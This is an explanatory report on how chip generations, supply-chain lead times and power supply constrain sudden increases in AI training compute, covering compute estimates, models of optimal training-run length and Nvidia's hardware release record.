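# How chip generations, lead times and power supply limit sudden increases in AI training

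## What sets the size of a training run

Training an AI model means feeding a large amount of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers a little at each step. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Specialised chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, do the arithmetic, and developers now use hundreds of thousands of them on a single model. Before a developer can use the chips, somebody has to design, make and deliver them, put up a building to house them and supply it with electricity. Each step has its own lead time, which is the wait between committing to buy or build something and being able to use it.

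The waits matter because AI developers compete. Racing means putting speed ahead of cost or caution because a rival might get there first. A racing developer has a reason to attempt a sudden scale-up, which is an increase in training compute, made within months, that is well above the usual yearly growth. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. That is a little more than a doubling every six months, so a developer that doubles its training compute in half a year is only keeping up. A tenfold increase in the same period would be a sudden scale-up.

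### Four factors

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers often keep the total to themselves, but outsiders can estimate it from the hardware, with a formula that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time

The Nvidia H100 dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists its speed at 16-bit precision as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity the speed halves, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which leaves about 10^15 FLOP per second. No large run reaches this peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Large runs typically achieve 30 to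 50 per cent of it, according to *Estimation*, the method notes for Epoch AI's database of models. At 40 per cent, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is a realistic size for a frontier model of 2025. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February of that year, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that would take nearly five months. These numbers are rough, because Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects to be within a factor of three. Most public figures on the subject also come from Epoch AI, so a mistaken assumption there would affect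 much of the evidence.

Suppose the developer in the example now wants a run ten times as large. On the same chips, it would take 900 days, and on the fivefold trend the frontier would have grown about fiftyfold by then. Better software might raise the share of peak performance that the chips achieve from 40 to 50 per cent, which would increase the total by a quarter. Even perfect use would multiply it by only 2.5. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but developers have already gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Faster chips come with each new hardware generation, meaning a new accelerator design together with the memory, links and rack sold with it. Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, which helps but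 falls far short of a tenfold increase.

So most of a tenfold jump has to come from using more chips. Past growth came from a more even mix of sources. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that more chips supplied about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer runs about 33 per cent and better chips about 27 per cent. For only the five largest models at any time, Epoch AI found that the share from more chips rose to 48 per cent. Longer runs cannot supply a third of the growth forever, and Epoch AI thinks an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers compensate with still more chips.

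More chips need more electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern building, which brings the total to about 138 megawatts. Ten times as many H100s would need nearly 1.4 gigawatts, more than the average consumption of Seattle. A newer generation would need less power for the same work, since leading chips do about 40 per cent more work per watt each year.

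### The stock and the run

A developer's compute stock is all the accelerators it is running at one time, which is much more than the part used for any one model. Stocks mix several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one H100, and a chip with twice the peak speed counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak 8-bit operations per second to convert the world stock.

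The unit is convenient but a little crude, because it is based on peak speed, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed but slower links. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assume that it achieves only 15 to 35 per cent of peak in the main phase of training. The distortion can be larger for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

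Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that between 12 and 16 million were running. The five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, and SpaceX's AI arm about 615,000. These figures include chips that developers use but don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

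The 100,000 chips in the worked example are a small fraction of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Serving customers took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The rest went to research and development, and the final runs that produce released models are a small part of that. R&D also includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies that had published their accounts, they estimated 12.3 per cent (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax). These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

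A run can also use a large share of a developer's chips for a few months and still account for a small share of its compute spending that year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024, while its total stock grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e over the year.

This gap between stock and run can create a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a developer is not yet using for its largest training runs but could quickly switch to them. If OpenAI had used its entire end-of-2025 stock to train one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, the run would have used 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP by the formula, about eleven times the training compute of Grok 4. The half used for R&D would alone have provided more than five times Grok 4's compute. After GPT-5 turned out to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI similarly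 argued that scaling could "come back with a vengeance" because construction had continued while runs stopped growing.

In practice, a developer could reach only part of that ceiling. Its chips are spread across many sites, and training across several sites adds points of failure. Diverting the chips that serve customers would interrupt their service. The developer also needs chips for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described experiments as essential before a long and costly run, because a developer wants to know that the algorithm is right before committing the money.

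### From design to first run

Any growth beyond the existing stock has to come through the supply chain, which starts with the design of an accelerator. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD decide what the circuit must do, then use software to turn the logic into a physical layout for one manufacturing process. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to IAPS. Sometimes two companies split the work. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders.

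The orders nearly always go to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It builds the chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Ultraviolet light passes through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch away the material the pattern leaves bare. The cycle repeats layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest patterns.

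SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically, so that the processor can fetch data fast enough to keep working. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The processor and memory are joined in a step called advanced packaging. The packager cuts the processor wafer into separate dies, tests them, and mounts the good ones beside the HBM on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC also does this step, for Nvidia's chips among others, with a process it calls CoWoS.

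The finished accelerator goes onto a board and then into a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. The standard rack for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates fixed to the chips. The building therefore needs pipes, pumps and large outdoor chillers, and an older data centre cannot use the racks until it has added them.

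The last requirement is a power connection. A site can draw on the grid, burn gas in its own turbines, or start with one and add the other. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start with gas and add grid power later. Once the power is on, technicians install the racks and link them into one network, and a training run can start.

Many of these steps overlap. For example, a builder can pour concrete while TSMC is still processing wafers. The wait for a new cluster is therefore roughly as long as the slowest sequence of steps. Speeding up any other sequence doesn't shorten the wait, and only leaves chips in storage or a data hall empty until the rest is ready.

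### Three hypotheses

What these delays do to a race is an empirical matter, and three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities.

Under common pacing, hardware supply holds every developer to much the same rate of growth. Evidence for it would be that a developer that spent heavily or took unusual risks met higher prices and longer queues, and ended up with little more compute than its rivals. Developers have had some freedom so far. OpenAI's stock of compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew threefold, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. But a developer can outgrow the world only by taking a larger share of its compute, so common pacing could become true by 2030 even if it is false today. Epoch AI worked through a case in which the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the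 world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80 per cent within five, after which they can grow no faster than chip production allows.

The predictable jumps hypothesis is that compute rises in steps, when a new chip generation ships or a large site opens, and that outsiders can see the steps coming. Uneven growth alone would be weak evidence for this. Stronger evidence would be a forecast, made from public information before the event, that got the date and size roughly right. Such forecasts seem possible because large sites need permits and their chillers are visible in satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) relies on both sources.

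A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few parties that they could stop or slow everyone who depends on it by refusing to supply. The step must also have no substitute. ASML, TSMC and the three HBM makers are the obvious candidates. Evidence for the chokepoint hypothesis would be a case in which a supplier refused and the affected developers stopped growing and found no alternative. Huawei is a partial counterexample. After American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, it built its accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain, and these made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

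More than one hypothesis can be true. If a supplier at a chokepoint rationed its output evenly, that alone would produce common pacing. The hardware overhang complicates all three hypotheses, because a developer could move chips from customers and experiments to one enormous run. It would need no new deliveries or supplier's consent, and satellite images would show no new building.

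## Mathematical models of when to start a run, and how they fit past runs

A developer with the money for a large run still has to decide when to start. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so a developer that waits gets more out of each dollar but has less time to train before the model is due. Simple models of this trade-off give a rough maximum for how long a run should last, which limits how far a developer in a race can make up for missing chips by training longer. They also show when it makes sense to wait for the next hardware generation.

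### Waiting for a faster machine

The basic result comes from a paper by astronomers, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

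Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. A researcher who waits s months can buy one that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and will finish after this many months:

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shrinks the second, at first by N × ln 2 / 18 months, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Waiting therefore helps only if N is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once, and a longer one if it starts when the computers on sale can complete it in 26 months. For example, a 41-month job should wait a year and then run for 26 months, which finishes it about three months sooner than starting immediately.

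No developer trains a model for anything close to 26 months, so on these numbers nobody should wait to start a run. But algorithms improve as well as chips, which makes the critical time considerably shorter.

### The longest training run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned the question round. They asked how much computing a developer can get done by a deadline T with a fixed sum of money. The developer buys chips on a start date S and runs them until T. If H(S) is the speed that a dollar buys on that date, the total computing per dollar is:

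H(S) × (T − S)

They assumed that H grows exponentially at a rate g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A short delay raises H(S) by a fraction g per year of delay, and cuts the remaining time by a fraction 1/(T − S). The best start date is the one at which the gain and the loss cancel. In calculus terms, the derivative with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], and setting it to zero gives:

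T − S = 1/g

The best run length depends only on the rate of improvement, g, and not on the size of the budget or the date of the deadline. This matches the astronomers' answer of 26 months, which is 1/g for an 18-month doubling time.

In 2022, performance per dollar was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.28 and the best run about 3.6 years long. Better algorithms shorten the best run. If next year's training methods will need less computing for the same result, a developer has another reason to wait, and the two growth rates add up. Sevilla and colleagues used an older estimate from image recognition, a 44-fold gain over seven years, and got a best run of 1.2 years. Budgets were also growing, and a developer that expected more money later but couldn't add chips during a run should train for only 6.5 months.

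Epoch AI redid the calculation in 2025 with newer rates. Hardware performance per dollar was growing 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The natural logarithms of these rates, 0.30 and 1.10, add up to 1.40, and 1/1.40 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Nearly four fifths of the total rate in that sum comes from algorithms, and the figure for algorithms is the least certain number in it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) has an estimate of about threefold, but its authors derived it from the falling price of running open models, which is only loosely related to the cost of training them. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about tenfold, and his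 80 per cent interval stretches from twofold to fiftyfold. With hardware at 1.35-fold, the formula turns these rates into very different run lengths:

| Yearly gain from software | Source of the rate | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 15.6 months |
| 3× | Epoch AI, 2025 update | 8.6 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 4.6 months |
| 50× | Epoch AI, top of Ho's range | 2.8 months |

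The tenfold rate probably overstates the case for waiting. Ho counts better data and better post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. A developer can apply new post-training methods to a model whose main run started long before, so they are no reason to delay that run. The formula should include only improvements that a developer has to settle at the start, such as the model's basic design.

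### Whether runs are getting longer

The 2025 update also forecast when frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit. Epoch AI used 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release and with a known or estimated training time. Their training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

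The date matters because longer runs have let training compute grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also gives an estimate for a looser cap of one year, which the trend would reach around March 2029. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 4.8-fold a year to about 3.2-fold. Once every developer has reached the limit, differences in training compute have to come mainly from differences in hardware, and it becomes more plausible that chip supply sets a common pace for all of them.

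The evidence that runs are still lengthening is weak. Epoch AI's table of run lengths has GPT-4 at 95 days (released March 2023), Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 100 days (December 2023), Llama 3.1 at 89 days (July 2024) and Grok 3 at 90 days (February 2025). Training compute rose about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but run length didn't rise. Projected back from the May 2027 crossing, the trend gives about four months for a model released when Grok 3 was. The estimate of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 and the rough figure of nearly five months for Grok 4 are consistent with that.

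The same trend implies frontier runs of about seven and a half months by December 2026. No published run length is close to that, although developers now publish very few. The most detailed recent disclosure, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is for a smaller model and describes a main training phase on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The notes in *MAI-1* calculate from Microsoft's figures on lost time that this phase took about 510 hours, or three weeks. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, it used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's total. This phase is weak evidence of how long frontier runs last, though it does show that a company with plenty of chips saw no need to train this model for months.

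The evidence on the leading developers is only indirect. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) tested models on dated news events to find when their knowledge ends. The results suggested that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards were all built on one base run, with data ending in late December 2025. Shankar stresses that this is informed guesswork, and it doesn't reveal how long the base run took. The finding does weaken Epoch AI's argument that frequent product releases favour short runs, because a developer can release improved versions of an existing base model while a longer run continues.

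So the newer run lengths are consistent with the ceiling, but they are only weak evidence that runs are trending towards it. If the effective rate of software progress is closer to tenfold than threefold, runs of three to five months may already be about as long as they should be.

### One new generation at a time

The formulas above treat progress as smooth, but chips improve in steps. Sevilla and colleagues thought that steps would change the best run length by a few months at most. But steps make a large difference to the decision to wait, as a simple illustration shows. The illustration is not a published model, and its numbers are invented.

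Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T months away. Chips on sale today do one unit of work per month for that budget. A new generation will do k units per month for the same money, but the developer can't have it running for another w months. Starting now yields T units by the deadline. Waiting yields k × (T − w). Waiting is better if:

k × (T − w) > T, which rearranges to T > kw / (k − 1)

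If the new chips are twice as good per dollar and six months away, then k = 2 and w = 6, and the threshold is 12 months. A developer with 18 months to go would get 24 units by waiting and 18 by starting now. With nine months to go, it would get six by waiting and nine by starting now. The threshold is very sensitive to k, falling to nine months at k = 3 and rising to 18 at k = 1.5.

The gain, k, has to be measured per dollar, but headline figures are usually per chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports benchmarks in which Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 trained two large models at about three times the speed of an H100. If such a chip cost twice as much, k would be 1.5. The wait, w, lasts until the chips are running in a data centre with power, which can be long after the launch. Adding a six-month delivery queue to the six months in the example would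 double w and raise the threshold from 12 months to 24. Long lead times therefore make waiting less attractive, and a developer at the front of the queue has more reason to wait than one at the back.

Steps also bunch the starting dates together. In this example, no sensible developer starts in month three, because it would lose three months and still be using the old chips. Everyone either starts now or waits until the new chips are running. If several developers have distant deadlines and get their chips at about the same time, their large runs will begin together, and outsiders who know the delivery schedule can predict when this jump will happen.

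Competition discourages developers from waiting for new chips. If a rival is about to release a strong model, a developer has less time to finish a new model that would still be worth having. Suppose that two developers each have 18 months and both plan to wait. If one switches to a nine-month schedule and starts on old chips, it will finish a model with nine units of training when the other is only three months into its run. The second developer can foresee this, so it has a reason to start on old chips too. Both then release models sooner, but with much less training than the 24 units they had planned. In this example, racing makes the jump in training compute smaller.

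Economists have studied the same choice in other industries. Kort and Huisman (2004) modelled two firms that can adopt a current technology or wait for a better one, which will arrive at an unknown date. If only the current technology were available, each firm would try to adopt it just before the other, in a preemption game. In the version of the model in *Strategic Technology Adoption Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements*, the outcome depends largely on how likely the new technology is to arrive very soon. If an early arrival is improbable, both firms act as if the new technology did not exist. This suggests that a new chip generation can make competing AI developers wait a little before starting a run if its delivery date is firm and near, but that a vague promise of better chips will not.

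### The test on 95 runs

In the spring of 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI staff tested the 2022 model against past training runs. The combined database held 746 runs, but only 95 entries included the run length and other details the test required. If developers chose run lengths as the model describes, they should mostly have bought recent chips, and those that started early to train for longer should have bought less efficient ones.

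The student found neither pattern. On average, the GPU in a run had been on the market for 2.54 years, and the developer got about half the performance per dollar that the best available chip would have given. Among runs from the same year, longer ones did not use less efficient chips, except in 2016, which had four data points. Runs above 10^20 FLOP looked no better, as their GPUs were three years old on average. People connected with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that researchers rarely plan around future chips because they find the improvements too hard to predict.

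This is good evidence that most researchers did not decide in the way the model describes, but weaker evidence about a race at the frontier. A run of 10^20 FLOP has less than a millionth of Grok 3's training compute, so the "larger" group includes many modest projects whose researchers may have used the machines they already had. The price comparisons also leave out runs on Google's TPUs, because Google rented those chips out and did not sell them. More basically, the trade-off might not appear because new chips came out every year or two, while most runs lasted a few months at most. Under the stepwise rule, the deadline was usually closer than the next generation, so a developer would have had no benefit from delaying.

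The model's upper limit on run length fit past runs better than its account of how developers behave. The longest of the 95 runs took six months, which exceeded only the shortest limit proposed at the time, 5.4 months. In a later reply to the criticism, an Epoch AI researcher conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But he still expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Developers that care about speed will train for less time than those that care only about computing per dollar, so the model can give a valid upper limit even if it is wrong about how developers decide.

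That defence is reasonable, but the bound has passed only an easy test, since many other theories would also predict that nobody trains for years. The record has also changed. The six-month run dated from 2019, and the only run from that year in Epoch AI's current table that is anywhere near as long is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. The table now lists it at 296 days, or nearly ten months, above the central estimate of 8.6 months. OpenAI kept changing the system's design throughout. A new version trained from scratch with the final design needed a fifth of the training to beat the original in 98 per cent of games. So developers can exceed the limit, but doing so was very inefficient in this case, much as the model would predict.

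### Renting chips and adding them mid-run

The formula assigns the full price of the chips to a single run, although developers go on to use them to train the next model or serve customers. It fits even less well when a developer rents chips by the hour, because the developer pays only for the time it uses. Computing per dollar then depends only on the start date, and the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous number of chips.

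Frontier developers cannot rent enough chips to finish a training run in a fortnight, because training does not speed up indefinitely as chips are added and no rental market has hundreds of thousands of spare accelerators for so short a period. Sevilla and colleagues therefore limited the objection about renting to runs that need a small fraction of the available capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic do rent nearly all their chips, but a developer that leases a whole site for years is in much the same position as an owner. Renting and reuse both favour shorter runs on more chips, so the upper bound on run length still holds but is less useful for predicting what developers will do.

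The model also assumes that a run finishes on the chips it started with. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that developers could add new chips to a run in progress with some engineering effort, so it left growing budgets out of its update. Google DeepMind (2026) has since publicly demonstrated a training method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that can combine two TPU generations in a single run.

Being able to add chips later makes no difference with a fixed budget, because there is still one best moment to spend the money, but it matters when more money is on the way. Take the earlier example with k = 2 and w = 6, and suppose that the budget will double in month six. A developer that can't add chips later chooses between one unit of work per month now and four per month after the wait, so it should wait if the deadline is more than eight months away. A developer that can add chips will spend the extra money on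 new ones in month six whether or not it has already started, so that money is no longer a reason to wait, and the threshold returns to 12 months.

Better algorithms complicate this, because a developer can't easily change the design of a half-trained model. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026. With their original growth rates, being able to add chips lengthens the best run from 6.5 months to 10.2. The same equation gives between six and seven months with the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets. That is shorter than the 8.6 months of the 2025 update, which left budgets out. Chips that arrive during a run do most of their computing near its end, so a developer that starts later loses little computing and gets a better algorithm.

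If developers can add new accelerators to runs already under way, a new chip generation no longer sets a common starting date. Training compute then rises as fast as deliveries allow, which makes the predictable jump that the generation would otherwise cause less distinct.

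## What release records show about each new generation of chips

Whether a new generation of chips causes a sudden increase in training compute depends on how much better the new chips are and how quickly they replace the old ones. Nvidia's releases are the best evidence on both, because the company sells most of the world's AI chips and announces its plans years ahead.

### Nvidia's calendar

Nvidia releases a new architecture (a redesigned processor) about every two years, and an update to it in the year between. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* traces this yearly schedule to a financial presentation in October 2023. Buyers needed to know the schedule several years ahead because they had to have money, land, power and cooling ready at the same time. The dates below come mostly from Nvidia's own announcements and results.

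| Chip | Kind of release | Announced | Reached customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | New architecture (Ampere) | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| H100 | New architecture (Hopper) | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| H200 | Update | November 2023 | Mid-2024 |
| B200 | New architecture (Blackwell) | March 2024 | Around the end of 2024 |
| B300 | Update | March 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Rubin | New architecture | Named June 2024, launched January 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
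| Rubin Ultra | Update | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| Feynman | New architecture | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

The A100 was already shipping when Nvidia announced it. Since then, new architectures have reached customers roughly six to ten months after the launch event. Blackwell needed extra time because Nvidia had to change a mask to raise the share of chips that worked.

Nvidia's phrase "full production" is a poor guide to availability. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, Nvidia said the platform was in "full production" but that products would arrive in the second half of the year. The first systems were only powering on in July, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (2026).

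### Gains at the same precision

Headline comparisons between generations often mix different kinds of arithmetic. In January Tom's Hardware reported that Rubin has five times Blackwell's performance for inference and 3.5 times for training, both with 4-bit numbers. The inference comparison uses 50 petaFLOP per second for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). But Nvidia now labels the 50 as a figure with sparsity, while the 10 is a dense figure (without sparsity). The gain is 3.5-fold when both figures are dense.

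All speeds in the next table are dense. Rubin's figures come from Nvidia's current product page, and the main B200 figures come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. Ranges reflect the different servers in which Nvidia sells the same chip.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | – | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
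| H100 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2.3–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,000–1,200 W |
| B300 | 2.3–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 270 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,100–1,400 W |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | – |

At 16 bits, the gain from each new architecture has been shrinking. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the B200 about 2.4 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as the B200. At 8 bits, the gain has grown, from about 2.4-fold for the B200 to at least 3.5-fold for Rubin. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples the speed instead of doubling it.

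Rubin is a large step up for developers that train with 8-bit numbers, but a small one for those that still need 16-bit numbers. Counts in H100-equivalents will not show this difference, because a Rubin chip is equivalent to almost nine H100s at 8 bits but only about four at 16.

A yearly update can add little, as the B300's row shows. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 and 8 bits, and its improvements are in 4-bit speed and memory. Rubin Ultra should double Rubin's speed per package, but according to The Next Platform it will do so by putting four processor dies in each package instead of two. Each die will be no faster, and each package will need twice as many dies from the same factories.

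The gain is smaller still for a developer whose site has a fixed power supply, because each Rubin GPU needs more power than an H100. According to Nvidia's page, a 100-megawatt site can support 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts each including the rest of the building. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, the same site could support about 73,000 H100s. Replacing them all with Rubins would multiply the site's speed by 2.2 at 16 bits and by nearly five at 8 bits. The Rubin count assumes Nvidia's own data-centre design, so an ordinary building might support fewer.

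Prices are harder to establish because Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia charges more, the gain per dollar will shrink. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had already led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

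### Growth rates over the long run

The fullest study of these chips is Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300 in 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. These are the rates for the whole set and for the fastest chip of each year:

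| Measure | All 102 GPUs, growth per year | Fastest GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 69% |
| Memory size | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Price at release | 15% | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 9% |

Speed per dollar at 16 bits grew by 41 per cent a year across the whole set, clearly more slowly than speed itself. Memory bandwidth fell further behind, which makes it harder to keep the processor supplied with data. Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. They found that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate.

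The study's own growth rate of 62 per cent a year may also overstate future gains. GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. The new circuits and the tensor cores (units built for multiplying matrices) that followed in 2017 raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, and the 62 per cent rate includes this one-time gain. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew by about 53 per cent a year.

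The study has other limits. It uses theoretical peak speeds, and release prices were hard to find. Nvidia has published less detail about recent chips, so the study infers some Blackwell values from figures for eight-chip boards. It also leaves out 8-bit and 4-bit speeds because they usually move in proportion to 16-bit speed. That was a reasonable assumption for most chips up to 2025, but it does not hold for Rubin.

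A developer's computing power also depends on how many chips it installs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) separates growth in the number of chips from growth in the speed of each chip. It compiles data on about 500 systems and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 1.8), and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6-fold (1.5 to 1.7).

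The growth rate per chip agrees with the 62 per cent that Del Sozzo and colleagues report. It is faster than the 38 per cent a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, probably because the largest systems use the best chips on sale. The data from Pilz and colleagues cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and their coverage of Google's TPUs is especially sparse.

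Every developer that buys from Nvidia can get much the same improvement per chip, so better chips tend to help rivals about equally, and a developer pulls ahead mainly by installing more of them. At 1.6-fold a year, chips improve by a factor of about 2.6 in two years, so a tenfold scale-up that coincided with a new architecture would still need almost four times as many chips.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

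New chips take years to make up most of the world's stock. In the systems that Pilz and colleagues tracked, Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90 per cent of performance from 2019 to 2021. The A100 appeared in 2020 but did not become the most common chip until 2023. The H100 reached customers in October 2022 and supplied more than half of total performance by July 2024, about 21 months later.

Rubin's first sales show the start of the same process. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and Rubin brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov. That was a record in dollars for a new product, but less than a fifth of data-centre revenue. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, which ended in January 2025. That was nearly a third of data-centre revenue, which was much smaller then.

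Because production switches to a new generation gradually, buyers get only part of the improvement at first. Suppose, as a rough example, that Rubin provides twice as much computing per dollar as Blackwell. If buyers spend a fifth of their money on Rubin and the rest on Blackwell, they get 20 per cent more computing than if they had bought only Blackwell. They get the full doubling on new purchases only when Nvidia has moved all its production to Rubin, and even then they keep running the older chips they already own.

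An updated chip can replace its predecessor in new shipments faster than an entirely new design can. Nvidia said that the B300 generation supplied about two thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to October 2025, months after its first deliveries. The B300 fits the same rack design as the B200, so customers had less to rebuild. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, says Rubin uses that rack too, which should help its shipments grow faster.

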